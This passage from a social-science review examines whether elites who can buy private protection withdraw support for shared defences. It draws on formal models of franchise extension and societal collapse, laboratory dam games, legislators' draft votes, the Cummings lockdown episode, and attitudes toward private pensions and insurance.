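The example counts every loss in money, although most people would pay more than the expected value to avoid a small chance of death. It also treats the elite as a single decision-maker and assumes a shelter that removes 80% of the loss, which is unlikely unless the owner's income comes from somewhere safe.

### Sharing power to prevent a revolt

In the models so far, the elite has been free to refuse to pay. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) modelled an elite that fears the consequences of refusing. They wanted to explain why rich people who controlled the government would give the vote to a poor majority that would use it to tax them. Their answer combines the threat of revolution with the commitment problem.

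In the model, a revolution always succeeds if the poor attempt one, but it destroys some or all of the country's wealth. In most periods it would destroy everything, so the poor don't try. Occasionally conditions make revolt worthwhile, and the elite has to make a concession. It could tax itself and hand out the money, but the poor know that it will stop paying once the danger has passed. If such moments are rare, a single round of payments isn't enough to prevent a revolt. Giving the poor the vote is a more credible promise because, by assumption, the elite cannot take it back, so poor voters will go on setting taxes even when revolt is not a threat.

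In this model, when the poor are well organised and can threaten revolt often, the elite may not need to give them the vote, because the poor can expect the threat, and so the payments, to return. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite loses everything in a revolution. Suppose that a rich family has an income of 100 under elite rule, 60 under democracy and nothing after a revolution. It will accept democracy to avoid a revolution. But if the family can leave the country at any time and keep an income of 70, it is no worse off after a revolution than under democracy, so it loses nothing by refusing to share power. Guards and foreign passports could therefore make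 elites less willing to compromise, and automated weapons could do the same by making revolts less likely to succeed.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people can escape taxes by putting their capital into home production, which earns less than the market but which the state cannot tax. If capital earns 10 in the market and 4 at home, everyone would switch to home production if the tax rose above 60%, so 60% is the highest rate that raises any money. If capital earns 8 at home, the highest rate is 20%. Both rich and poor can use home production, but hiding money abroad would also limit what the state can collect.

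Lowering the limit on taxes makes temporary payments smaller, so the elite may have to offer the vote where money would once have been enough. The elite also lose less by conceding the vote, since the new voters cannot tax the rich very much. Up to a point, protection from taxes can therefore encourage elites to share power, which partly supports Montesquieu's optimism about mobile wealth. But if the limit falls far enough, the poor gain too little from democracy and revolt anyway.

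The elite might also resort to force. Acemoglu and Robinson's later model, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, allows the rich to overthrow a democracy that taxes them too heavily. Very unequal societies may then alternate between democracy and dictatorship, or remain under a repressive government.

Later work has raised problems with several parts of the original argument. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected Proposition 1, which sets out when an elite will offer the vote instead of temporary payments, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to that correction. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the British reform of 1832. They had cited the statements as evidence that he acted from fear of revolution. The model also assumes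 that poor voters will tax the rich as much as they can, but Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues concluded that democracy does not reduce inequality uniformly. If poor voters tax the rich less than they could, the vote costs the elite less but is also worth less to the poor.

### Sharing power to get a public good

Elites may also widen the vote to get something the existing political system fails to provide. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) illustrates this with a model of an election. In a simple version, 100 citizens have one dollar each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. For $100, the government could build waterworks worth $3 to every citizen.

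One party promises the waterworks. Its rival promises to collect the same $100 and share it among 33 of the 50 elite voters, who would get slightly more than $3 each. Those 33 are a majority, so the rival wins. The other 17 members of the elite and the 50 people without a vote get nothing.

If all 100 citizens can vote, the rival can still buy only 33 votes, which is no longer a majority. Both parties therefore promise the waterworks, and everyone receives $3 in benefits. Of the original voters, 17 are much better off and 33 do about as well as before. A member of the elite who didn't know which group he would be in would vote to widen the franchise, even with no danger of a revolt.

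In the full model, voters have party loyalties as well as material interests, and politicians direct their favours at the groups whose votes are easiest to win. Those groups never strictly gain from a wider franchise. The rest of the elite gains if the public good is valuable enough, and may then form a majority for reform. If the public good isn't worth much, the entire elite opposes reform, because it would only mean sharing the money with more people.

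Private protection would push the elite towards that second outcome. Suppose its members have their own wells, so the waterworks are worth only $1.50 to each of them. They would gain more by keeping the $100 among themselves, at an average of $2 each. The waterworks are still worth $3 to each of the other 50 citizens, but those citizens have no vote, and the elite no longer has a reason to give them one. Lizzeri and Persico assume that everyone values the public good equally, so this example goes beyond their model, but the same arithmetic applies.

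*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* classes their model as a "collective-action" theory, in which elites widen the vote only when they cannot finance a valuable public project alone. An elite that can afford a private substitute may not need the project. The paper itself explains the 1832 reform differently, arguing that the reformers mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

The two accounts of suffrage differ on which kinds of insulation weaken an elite's motive for sharing power. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, an elite with a safe private water supply loses interest in sharing power, but guards at its gates make no difference because they don't protect it from cholera. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, guards weaken the motive because they protect against unrest, and the water supply has no effect. A refuge abroad could weaken both motives. Lizzeri and Persico consider the explanations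 compatible, and nineteenth-century British elites had reason to fear both unrest and the epidemics that spread from poor districts to rich ones.

### Wealth that delays the collapse

None of these models follows a danger as it builds up over centuries. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, simulated a society that slowly uses up its natural resources. They adapted a standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which humans take the place of the wolves and nature the place of the rabbits. HANDY tracks four quantities:

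- The number of commoners, who do all the work of extracting resources, rises with births and falls with deaths.
- The number of elites changes in the same way, but elites don't extract anything.
- Nature regrows, fastest when it is at half its maximum, and shrinks as commoners use it.
- Stored wealth increases with what the commoners produce and decreases with what both groups consume.

In normal times each commoner consumes a subsistence wage and each member of the elite consumes *κ* times as much. When stored wealth falls below a threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion to the wealth that remains. Commoners begin to starve at once because they were already living at subsistence. If *κ* is 100, the elites don't fall below subsistence until wealth has dropped to 1% of the threshold.

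In one simulation with *κ* at 100, Motesharrei and colleagues began with a tiny elite and an extraction rate that would have been sustainable with no elite. For about 500 years the society looked almost the same as one without an elite. Then the elite grew and consumed so much that the commoners starved. The elite died out after them, while nature recovered. When extraction was fifteen times the sustainable rate, nature ran out too and the collapse came much faster.

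In the model by Motesharrei and colleagues, a society without elites still collapsed permanently when it extracted resources at 5.5 times the best rate, so inequality was not necessary for collapse. Inequality did not always cause collapse either, since adjusting birth rates and extraction could produce a stable unequal society with *κ* at 10.

They believe that this "buffer of wealth" lets elites continue with "business as usual" while a catastrophe approaches, and that it probably helps explain why Roman and Mayan elites allowed their societies to collapse. A delay can act like partial insulation. If people discount future losses by 5% a year, postponing a loss by five years lowers its present value by about 22%. That would be just enough to turn the elite in the earlier example against a programme it had to pay for now.

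But nobody in HANDY makes such a choice. The rate of extraction and the degree of inequality stay fixed throughout each simulation, so elites would behave the same whether they went hungry in the first year of a famine or after everyone else. The model shows that wealth can delay their suffering, but not that the delay stops them from acting, which is the claim that matters for elite withdrawal.

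Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed inequality is a limitation and describe the model as a framework for thought experiments, not a description of particular societies. The Roman and Mayan comparisons therefore illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody in the original model can move between classes, and it combines forests, which regrow, with coal, which doesn't. Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023), in *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model with Social Mobility*, changed both features. Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, added random shocks, but presented their version as a model of pre-industrial societies. The original is also hard to apply to a technological transition because it assumes that technology has no net effect on resource use, with gains in efficiency canceling out increases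 in consumption and extraction.

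## Laboratory experiments on private escape from a shared danger

Unlike the elites in the HANDY model, people in a laboratory experiment can choose whether to act. Researchers can offer them a private way out of a danger and see whether they stop contributing to the shared one. Gross and colleagues did this with their game version of the village dam, which 200 people played in 50 groups of four at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

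### The dam game

In each round, four players each received points and divided them among a public pool, a private pool and savings. If the public pool reached 180 points, all four kept their savings. A player who put enough into the private pool also kept their savings, but this protected nobody else. Anyone without protection lost everything for that round.

In half the groups each player received 90 points a round. In the other half, two richer players received 120 and two poorer ones 60. Every group played five blocks of ten rounds. In one block private protection was unavailable, and in the others it cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points.

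The danger in this game is certain and both kinds of protection work perfectly, so players need only compare what they would have left:

| Points left after paying for protection | Player with 90 | Player with 120 | Player with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, at a price of 75 | 15 | 45 | cannot afford it |
| Private, at a price of 65 | 25 | 55 | cannot afford it |
| Private, at a price of 55 | 35 | 65 | 5 |
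| Private, at a price of 45 | 45 | 75 | 15 |
| Public, if everyone pays 45 | 45 | 75 | 15 |
| Public, if everyone pays half of what they have | 45 | 60 | 30 |

When private protection was unavailable, 78% of groups built the public solution, and equal and unequal groups did about equally well. That share fell steadily as private protection became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the equal groups built the public solution, and 93% of their members bought private protection.

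That last result is less alarming than it looks, because four private solutions at 45 points each cost 180, the same as the public one, and remove the risk that someone else won't pay. But when private solutions cost more than that, the public solution would have saved the group points, and people still moved away from it as private protection got cheaper.

Among the unequal groups, 26% built the public solution even at a price of 45, and only 55% of members protected themselves privately. Some richer players evidently paid for a public solution they did not need. At this price, unequal groups cooperated more than equal ones, which one would not expect from a simple version of the claim about elites.

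### What the richer players could demand

The two poorer players had 120 points between them, so they needed at least 60 from the richer pair to build the public solution. If they got only 60, they would have to spend all their own points and would have no savings left to protect. Neither could afford private protection when it cost 65 or 75 points, whereas a richer player could buy it and keep 55 or 45 points, respectively.

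Gross and colleagues found that richer players often contributed nothing. When private protection was available, the poorer players put a larger share of their points into the public pool than anyone else and were the most likely to lose everything. Richer players tended to withdraw when the poorer ones had contributed little. The poorer ones then contributed more, especially when private protection was priced at 65 or 75 and only the richer pair could buy it. Gross and colleagues concluded that richer players were partly using private protection to coerce the others. Hirschman had described the threat to leave as a way to discipline governments, but in this experiment it put pressure on the players who could not leave.

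The table suggests why this threat grew stronger as the price fell. At a price of 75, a richer player does better by paying half their points for the dam than by leaving. At 55 they no longer do, so the poorer players have to accept a larger share of the dam's cost. At 45, a richer player has no selfish reason to pay more than 45. The poorer players would then keep 15 points each, the same as they could get alone, so they would gain from the dam only if the richer players paid more out of generosity.

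In a separate task, players decided how to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Richer players who gave the stranger more also contributed more to the public solution, and their poorer partners earned more. Poorer players' earnings therefore depended partly on whom they were grouped with.

After each block, the group could vote to let an outsider's decisions replace its own for the final round. Groups did so only 30% of the time. Of the poorer players, 51% voted for this, compared with 37% of the richer ones. The difference is modest, but on average both richer and poorer players voted in their own interest, because the 61 outsiders, who were paid a flat fee whatever the result, mostly chose public solutions and used them to shift money towards the poorer players. Still, about half of the poorer players voted against an arrangement that would probably have helped them. They may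 not have expected it to help, because nobody learned what the outsiders had decided until the experiment ended.

### Paying extra to be independent

If three members of an equal group pay 60 points each, the fourth can free-ride, paying nothing and keeping 90. A member who chooses self-reliance and buys private protection for 75 points keeps 15, however much the others contribute.

Some people will pay much more to protect themselves alone than to share in a public solution. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, ran an earlier version of the experiment with 40 groups of four. Each player received 100 points over ten rounds. The public solution cost 160 points, or 40 per player, and private protection cost each player between 40 and 80. When private protection cost 40, 99% of players solved the problem alone. When it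 cost 80, twice a fair share of the public solution, 80% solved the problem collectively, but 15% still chose to act alone. On average, groups chose the public solution only when private protection cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share.

Groups could have saved an average of 45 points by coordinating on the public solution. They wasted the most at the middle prices, when some players paid for the dam while others built walls. At the lowest and highest prices, nearly everyone agreed on what to do.

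Gross and De Dreu found little sign that people who chose private protection were especially selfish. Players who free-rode when private protection was expensive were no more likely than cooperators to buy it when it became cheaper. Generosity towards a stranger predicted slightly higher public contributions but did not predict private spending. Gross and De Dreu suggest that a wish to be self-reliant may be separate from selfishness, but their design cannot distinguish that wish from fear that the group will fail. Their players all had equal resources. In the later unequal groups, a richer player who withdrew could leave somebody else unable to escape, which may be why generosity mattered more in those groups.

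In a second experiment, Gross and De Dreu let players punish each other. For each point a player spent on punishment, the target lost three. With punishment allowed, groups built the public solution more often but ended up poorer overall. Players mostly left free-riders alone. Players who contributed more than their fair share punished those who protected themselves, and those players then retaliated.

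### The same choice in 34 countries

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, ran a similar game with 7,504 students. Each group had two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor ones with 80. The public solution cost the group 160, and a private one cost each player 60. If everyone paid the same share of their wealth for the public solution, a rich player would keep 72 and a poor one 48. If each bought a private solution instead, they would keep 60 and 20. Everyone was better off cooperating, but a rich player gained only 12 units from it, compared with 28 for a poor one.

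Across all countries, 62% of rich players bought private protection, compared with 32% of poor ones, and the rich bought it more often in every country. On average, the rich contributed slightly more to the public solution than the poor, about 38 units compared with 32. But this was only 31% of their wealth, and participants had said before the game that about 43% would be fair. The poor contributed 40% of theirs. 16% of poor players and 6% of rich ones had no protection and lost everything.

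About 61% of groups built the public solution, but in four-fifths of those at least one member had also bought private protection. The average group finished with 86 units, compared with the 240 it would have had if everyone had used only the public solution and the 160 if everyone had protected themselves. The private option therefore only partly explains the losses, since groups would have done much better if everyone had taken it. Groups in which three players had private protection did worst, finishing with an average of 54 units.

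Every group in the international study could buy private protection, so the study cannot show how many groups would have built the public solution without that option. The Leiden experiments provide better evidence on that question, but the international study shows that the difference between rich and poor was not limited to the Netherlands.

Malthouse and colleagues also varied how people became rich. Some scored well on an arithmetic task, and others won a lottery. Private protection was bought by 63% of those who had earned their wealth and 62% of those who had won it. Reminding the rich of their good fortune may therefore do little to make them contribute.

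When Scientific American's *How We Roll* reported the first Leiden study, psychologist Michael Varnum guessed that people would prefer private solutions more strongly in more unequal countries with less generous public benefits, such as the United States. Malthouse and colleagues found that only cultural values helped explain the differences between countries. Players bought more private protection in countries whose cultures accept hierarchy and less in those that emphasise harmony. This analysis was exploratory, and students in different countries may have understood the game differently.

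Almost everywhere, groups that contributed more in the first round were more likely to succeed, as were groups with more members who matched what others gave. These patterns do not prove that early contributions cause success, because groups that start generously may contain more generous people.

### Unequal wealth and unequal danger

In older experiments called collective-risk games, players cannot buy a way out. They contribute to a common target over several rounds, and if the group misses it, they may lose whatever money they have left. These games help show whether the trouble comes from inequality itself or from the ability to escape.

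Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues found in 2011 that groups with unequal wealth missed the target more often. Letting players announce how much they intended to give did a great deal to help groups reach it, and in successful groups the rich tended to contribute more from early on. That year, Manfred Milinski and colleagues reported that rich players would make up for poor players' missing contributions when the group also had to reach an intermediate target. Rich people who face the same danger as everyone else may therefore pay more than their share to prevent it, particularly if part of the loss could come soon.

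In 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West varied players' risk of loss as well as their wealth. Groups did particularly badly when the poor were also more likely to suffer the loss. Of these games, this one most resembles elite insulation, because the richest players had the least reason to fear failure.

*When Fairness Is Not Enough* describes another game with unequal wealth, in which richer players were generally reluctant to give up money. Groups succeeded largely because poorer players contributed considerably more than they had said was fair. Groups that did not know whether luck or merit had determined their wealth succeeded more often, but Malthouse and colleagues found no such advantage when they added private protection.

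Inequality can also increase cooperation. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, people who began with unequal wealth cooperated more than those who began as equals, though the experiment tested cooperation between partners rather than protection from a common disaster. Across these experiments, unequal wealth alone is a poor predictor of whether a group will cooperate, but it seems to do more harm when it also gives the rich less to fear.

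### Voting to give up private protection

A group might do better to forbid private protection if it undermines shared protection. *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality* (Gross and Böhm, 2020) reports two preregistered studies that gave groups this choice. The groups "overwhelmingly" voted to abolish private solutions. Cooperation then increased and inequality fell, particularly where some members had been more able to protect themselves than others.

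Support for abolishing private solutions was weaker when they were cheaper. This makes sense for an individual voter, who gives up little by banning something barely affordable. But cheap private protection had also reduced public solutions the most in the dam game, so a group is least willing to forbid private protection when its members are most tempted to use it.

The experimental groups also had an easier task than a government that wants to stop people opting out. In *Cooperation or Self-Reliance*, Kuzeljevic (2025) describes groups of three poorer members with 80 points and two richer ones with 130. If each person has one vote, the poorer members can outvote the richer ones. Real elites can spend money to defeat a proposal or move somewhere it doesn't apply.

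Kuzeljevic tested whether rich people would support public protection more if they thought they could become poor. The 125 participants imagined being rich or poor members of a group of five, with wealth that was either fixed or might change halfway through. Rich participants with a 75% chance of becoming poor contributed no more to the public solution than rich participants whose position was secure. Poor participants with a 50% chance of becoming rich contributed less.

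The design may explain part of this. Private protection cost 70, and a rich participant who became poor would still have received 105 in total, so they could still have bought it. A poor participant who became rich would also have received 105 instead of 80, which made private protection more affordable. Everyone answered the questions about fixed wealth first, which may also have influenced their answers. A better test of the idea would need to make rich players uncertain whether their private protection would last.

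### Games without a government

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence for the second link in the claim, that private protection can make people contribute less to a common defence. Researchers in the Leiden experiments varied the price and availability of private protection for the same groups, so differences in personality or upbringing cannot explain the fall in cooperation. But several features of the games make withdrawal easier than it is in real life.

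The players do not pay taxes. As Warren, an editor at the British Psychological Society, points out, people usually have to help fund public services even if they use private ones. In the experiment, a player who buys private protection avoids the danger and can also give nothing to the public pool. If the rules had first taken 45 points from everyone for the dam, the rich could have built walls too without leaving the poor unprotected. In a real society, the rich could still use their influence to get such a tax reduced, as in the earlier calculation of when having a shelter leads an elite to oppose a public programme.

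Private protection is also expensive in the games, where it takes more than a third of a 120-point player's budget and leaves less for the dam. A billionaire who buys a shelter can still pay just as much for public protection, so only a loss of interest in it could reduce the contribution. The games do not measure that loss of interest separately from the effect of having fewer points left to spend.

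The stakes were small as well. Participants earned an average of €11.60 in the 2020 Leiden study and £5.20 in the international one, and most were students. Malthouse and colleagues note that students have behaved much like more representative samples in comparable experiments, but even those samples include few ministers or billionaires. Real elites might contribute more than participants who are rich only for a half-hour experiment, because they have constituents to answer to or a reputation as public benefactors to protect. They might also contribute less, because they have grown used to their advantages.

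The games offer only hints about legitimacy, the third link. The punishment in Gross and De Dreu's experiment suggests that people who contribute to a common defence resent those who withdraw from it. But the players they punished were their equals and held no authority. In the international game, players could see the total in the public pool but not who had bought private protection, so they had less to resent. The vote on bringing in an outsider is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring attitudes to government, but it measured demand for a new authority rather than loss of faith in an existing one.

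The poorer players contributed more when the richer players pulled out, which appears to contradict the fourth link's prediction that people will comply less. But they had little choice, because they would have lost their savings if they had refused to pay, and the rules gave them no way to replace the richer players or take their points. Citizens who cheat on their taxes usually keep the protection of the police and the fire brigade, and they can also protest outside a ministry, which the players could not do.

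## Evidence from legislators' sons, lockdown breaches and private insurance

During four wars of the twentieth century, members of the US Congress voted on whether the army could conscript young men. Some had sons of draft age, while others had only daughters of that age, whom the army did not draft. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) compared how these two groups voted to test whether people in power take a danger less seriously when it does not threaten their own families. The study bears on the second link in the claim, and it examines people who governed, whereas the laboratory games used students.

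### Legislators with draft-age sons

McGuirk and colleagues used census records, obituaries and other biographical sources to trace 5,737 children of 2,287 legislators. They then examined 140 votes between 1917 and 1974 that they could classify as for or against the draft. Legislators supported the draft 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son rather than a draft-age daughter lowered support by 7 to 11 percentage points, while belonging to the president's party raised it by about 11 points.

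The comparison assumes that the two groups would have voted alike if none of their children had faced the draft. This is plausible because parents don't choose whether they have a boy or a girl, and the groups did not differ detectably in party, age, seniority or income. The assumption would fail if raising boys changed a person's politics in general, so McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators who had the same total number of sons, some of whom were too old or too young for the draft. They also found that the two groups voted alike on matters unrelated to conscription.

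Legislators were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support the draft a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before. The estimates for single years are imprecise, but a separate comparison gives a similar result. Among legislators with one son, support was about 19 percentage points higher if the son was just over the age limit than if he was just under it. Support showed no such jump among legislators with one daughter. These results count against the explanation that legislators with draft-age sons learned more about the war and came to oppose conscription on everyone's behalf, because they should then have kept opposing it once their own sons were too old to serve.

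The danger that changed these votes was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, and a legislator could sometimes help a son into safer service. Their study may understate the effect of exposure on votes, since a legislator with a draft-age daughter might have had a son-in-law in danger.

This is strong evidence that self-interest affects how leaders vote. Because Congress imposed conscription, it is evidence of moral hazard as well as neglect. But it does not show that leaders govern better when they share the risk. A legislator who blocks the draft protects his own son, while the war may continue with volunteers. Blocking the draft can also be a mistake. In August 1941, less than four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend drafted soldiers'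 service. A few more members with draft-age sons could have defeated the bill and left the army much weaker.

In other wars, the same motive might have had results that many people would welcome. McGuirk and colleagues calculate that if every legislator had been exposed to the draft, draft supporters would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One was a 1970 Senate vote on a proposal that would have effectively ended the draft during the Vietnam War.

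Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when the draft seems to have been popular. By the Korean and Vietnam wars, that disadvantage had disappeared.

### The Cummings journey

Voters could not easily have known how a legislator's family affected a vote, but the third link in the claim requires people to notice that someone in power has escaped a burden. Millions did in Britain in May 2020, when two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 420 kilometres to a family estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. Other public figures had apologised and resigned after breaking the rules, but Cummings kept his job and the government defended him.

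Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 surveys that 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales completed between 24 April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. In England, confidence began a clear decline on 22 May, the day the story broke, and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. It had not recovered by 17 June.

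Fancourt and colleagues made two comparisons to check whether the story had caused the fall. First, people in Scotland and Wales rated their own devolved governments, which Cummings did not work for. Their confidence did not drop in the same way, so the cause was unlikely to be something that would have hurt any British government, such as bad news about the virus. Second, other questions in the same survey showed no fall in confidence in the health service or in the continued availability of food and medicine, so respondents had not become more pessimistic about everything.

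Neither comparison rules out another cause that affected only the government in London. Confidence in the government had already fallen once in England, after it announced on 10 May that it would start lifting the lockdown there. Confidence then held steady or rose slightly for almost two weeks, so the timing of the second fall is hard to explain without the Cummings affair.

The sociologist Robert Dingwall accepted that the fall was striking but doubted that Cummings alone had caused it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, he noted that other public figures had broken the rules earlier and suggested that Cummings's journey was the "last straw". He thought the case of Scotland's chief medical officer, who resigned, had probably done less damage because the response was decisive and the breach was clearly a one-off. If Dingwall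 is right, public reaction depends partly on whether a breach looks like part of a pattern and whether anyone faces consequences for it.

The survey question was also about the government's competence, not its right to make rules. In Easton's terms, the study shows a loss of specific support but does not show whether diffuse support changed.

### Did people stop following the rules?

The fourth link is that people who lose faith in their rulers should comply less. Fancourt and colleagues found that adherence to the guidelines was already declining before the story broke, and that the gap between England and the other two nations then widened. But England was also leaving lockdown sooner, so people there may have relaxed because the government had said they could.

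Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten British cities. In early June, 84% of those who had heard the story thought Cummings's actions were unjustified, and 68% were angry. Yet at least 90% of the panel said they often or very often kept their distance from friends, neighbours and other shoppers. As in the earlier surveys, distancing was closely related to social norms. For example, people were more likely to keep their distance if they thought their neighbours would disapprove of anyone who didn't.

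The story appears to have had two opposite effects on compliance. Some 84% of the panel believed that people in power bend the rules when they need to. This belief was strongly associated with thinking it acceptable to bend the rules oneself, and people who thought so complied less. But people who were angry with Cummings complied more than others with similar views. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have become an example of how not to behave. Compliance was self-reported, and the correlations do not establish that cynicism or anger affected it. People who already cared about the rules, for example, would have been angrier when somebody broke them.

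The episode supports the third link only for legal insulation. Cummings escaped the consequences of breaking a rule that his own government had made, but the journey did nothing obvious to protect him from the virus. A minister who spent the lockdown in a large house with a garden would have broken no rule, but would have had an easier time than a family in a small flat. The Cummings study cannot show whether people lose confidence in leaders who are lawfully better protected than everyone else.

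### Learning who dies in war

Experiments by the political scientist Douglas Kriner and the law professor Francis Shen come closer to that question because they concern an inequality that breaks no law. In *Invisible Inequality* (2016), they compared American casualty rates with local incomes. In the Second World War, rich and poor places had similar casualty rates. In every later war they examined, the places with the highest casualty rates were poorer than the rest, and by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the gap in typical family income had grown to more than $11,000. Yet in 2011, 45% of Americans believed rich and poor places were sharing the deaths equally.

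In a 2007 survey, Kriner and Shen told some respondents that many of the Americans killed in Iraq had come from disadvantaged communities. Of this group, 62% called the war a mistake, compared with 56% of the others. Two years later, Kriner and Shen asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in various future missions. People who knew about the inequality in past wars accepted fewer deaths for three of the missions, including eliminating Iran's nuclear programme, but not for stopping ethnic cleansing in Darfur. These respondents may have thought that a good enough cause justified an unequal sacrifice.

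Kriner and Shen ran a phone experiment about a possible war with Iran, according to Boston University. The average number of deaths people considered acceptable fell from 28,206 to 16,923 when they heard about the inequality. Few people can have a firm view on a number like that, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

In both the 2007 and 2009 experiments, a third group heard that rich and poor had shared the sacrifice equally. They answered much like people who had heard nothing, which suggests Americans tend to assume equal sacrifice until they hear otherwise. An elite's advantages may therefore do little harm to its standing as long as the public doesn't know about them.

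The reaction also depends on party. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans whether they would support a war to defend South Korea. Telling Democrats that the draft would return made them less supportive, but the drop was smaller when they were also told that it would make the sacrifice more equal. Neither piece of information changed Republicans' support.

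These experiments show that many people object to unequal danger even when nobody has broken a rule. But they concern inequality between richer and poorer communities in a volunteer army, where nobody has bought an exemption, as rich men could in the American Civil War. Kriner and Shen also measured support for wars, not for the government's right to wage them. A public that accepts fewer deaths may simply be restraining its leaders, which would be healthy.

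### Private pensions and public spending

Wars and pandemics are rare, but schools, pensions and health care affect people throughout their lives. *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* (Busemeyer and Iversen, 2020) models why high earners might stop supporting these public services once they can buy private ones.

Suppose the average income is $50,000 and the government uses a 1% tax, which raises $500 per person, to give everyone the same pension. Somebody who earns $100,000 pays $1,000 for a pension worth $500, but may still support the tax if there is no other way to get a pension. In the simplest version of the model, rich and poor prefer the same tax rate. Once private pensions are available, the high earner can buy a pension worth $1,000 with the same money and would rather not pay the tax. Somebody who earns $25,000 pays only $250 for the $500 public pension and still prefers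 it.

Private companies do not generally sell insurance against becoming poor. Busemeyer and Iversen therefore expected high earners to go on supporting a safety net aimed at people with low incomes, while opposing generous public pensions for everyone. They tested this with a 2006 survey that asked people in 20 rich democracies whether the government should spend more on various services. Their estimates for pensions, which cover 17 of the countries, are:

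| Pension system | Low earners who want more spending | High earners who want more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly public, less targeted at the poor | 71% | 52% |
| Mostly public, more targeted at the poor | 64% | 43% |
| More private, less targeted at the poor | 59% | 38% |
| More private, more targeted at the poor | 66% | 60% |

As the model predicts, high earners in countries with more private pensions were much more willing to spend on a targeted system than on a general one. But the table gives less support to the idea that private pensions widen the divide between the rich and everyone else. Where benefits were less targeted, support for extra spending was about 13 points lower among both high and low earners in countries with more private pensions, so the gap between the two groups was about 20 points whether private pensions were common or not. The model does not explain why support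 was lower among low earners.

The estimates also have wide margins of error. The survey asked about *more* spending, so people content with an already generous pension may have looked like opponents. Busemeyer and Iversen acknowledge that causation could be reversed, because countries whose people dislike public spending may be quicker to encourage private alternatives.

### People with private health insurance

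A more direct approach is to compare people who have private health insurance with people who don't. *Why are voluntary health insurance holders willing to pay tax* (Kullberg, Blomqvist and Winblad, 2026) reviews the few such studies from countries with tax-funded health care, and their results conflict. In one British study, people with private insurance supported existing health spending as much as anyone else but were less keen on increases. In another, they were less supportive of public spending on health. A Norwegian survey found no difference in whether people thought health care was the government's responsibility. A Swedish one found no difference in willingness to pay tax for health care, after allowing for income, education and political orientation.

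Controlling for political orientation is reasonable, since people on the right may be both more likely to buy insurance and less supportive of taxes. But if having insurance gradually moved people to the right, controlling for orientation would hide part of the effect of insurance. *Privatising, liberalising and dividing a welfare state without affecting universality*, a reply to the Swedish study, objected more broadly that the study had ignored rising inequality and a falling tax ratio. Even if insured people are no more likely than others to want lower taxes, private insurance could still make it easier for a government to let the public system decline.

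Kullberg and colleagues interviewed 19 Swedes with employer-paid private health insurance to find out why people with such cover still support the public system. The interviewees said they remained willing to pay tax for public health care, mainly because they believed everyone should have equal access to it. This may be easier to say in Sweden, where private insurance accounts for only about 1% of health spending and nobody can use it to avoid the tax. Most Swedes with private insurance also received it as a benefit at work, often without seeking a way out of the public system. Some interviewees were uneasy about getting treatment sooner than other people, so they may have wanted to appear generous.

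People who choose private insurance are likely to differ from everyone else before they buy it, which makes simple comparisons between the two groups hard to interpret. *New Zealand consumers’ perceptions of private insurance for pharmaceuticals* reports that people with less confidence in the public health system were more likely to have private cover, as were people with higher incomes. In South Africa, 79% of people who relied on public health care trusted the government to run a new national insurance scheme, compared with 49% of private patients with medical cover, according to *Perceptions of and support for national health insurance*. Private care might have lowered these patients' trust, but people who already distrusted the government had a reason to go private if they could afford it.

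One way to reduce this problem is to follow the same people over time, as Immergut and Burlacu (2017) did in *Welfare State Institutions and Welfare State Attitudes*, using a long-running German survey. Germans with high enough incomes can leave the public insurance system for a private one. Those who left were already less supportive of government health care, and their support fell further after they switched. People who kept their public insurance and bought extra private cover started out as supportive as everyone else, but they also became less supportive.

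This is the best evidence in these studies that private cover changes people's attitudes, though Immergut and Burlacu presented it only as a conference paper. It also shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. Even a study that follows the same people over time cannot rule out that something else, such as a promotion or a bad experience in a public hospital, led them both to buy insurance and to change their minds.

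The German and Swedish results may differ because Germans who leave the public system stop paying into it, which is closer to Hirschman's exit than a Swedish employee's second insurance policy is. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Germans who only bought extra cover also changed. Whether people chose the insurance themselves may matter too, since employers chose it for most of the Swedes.

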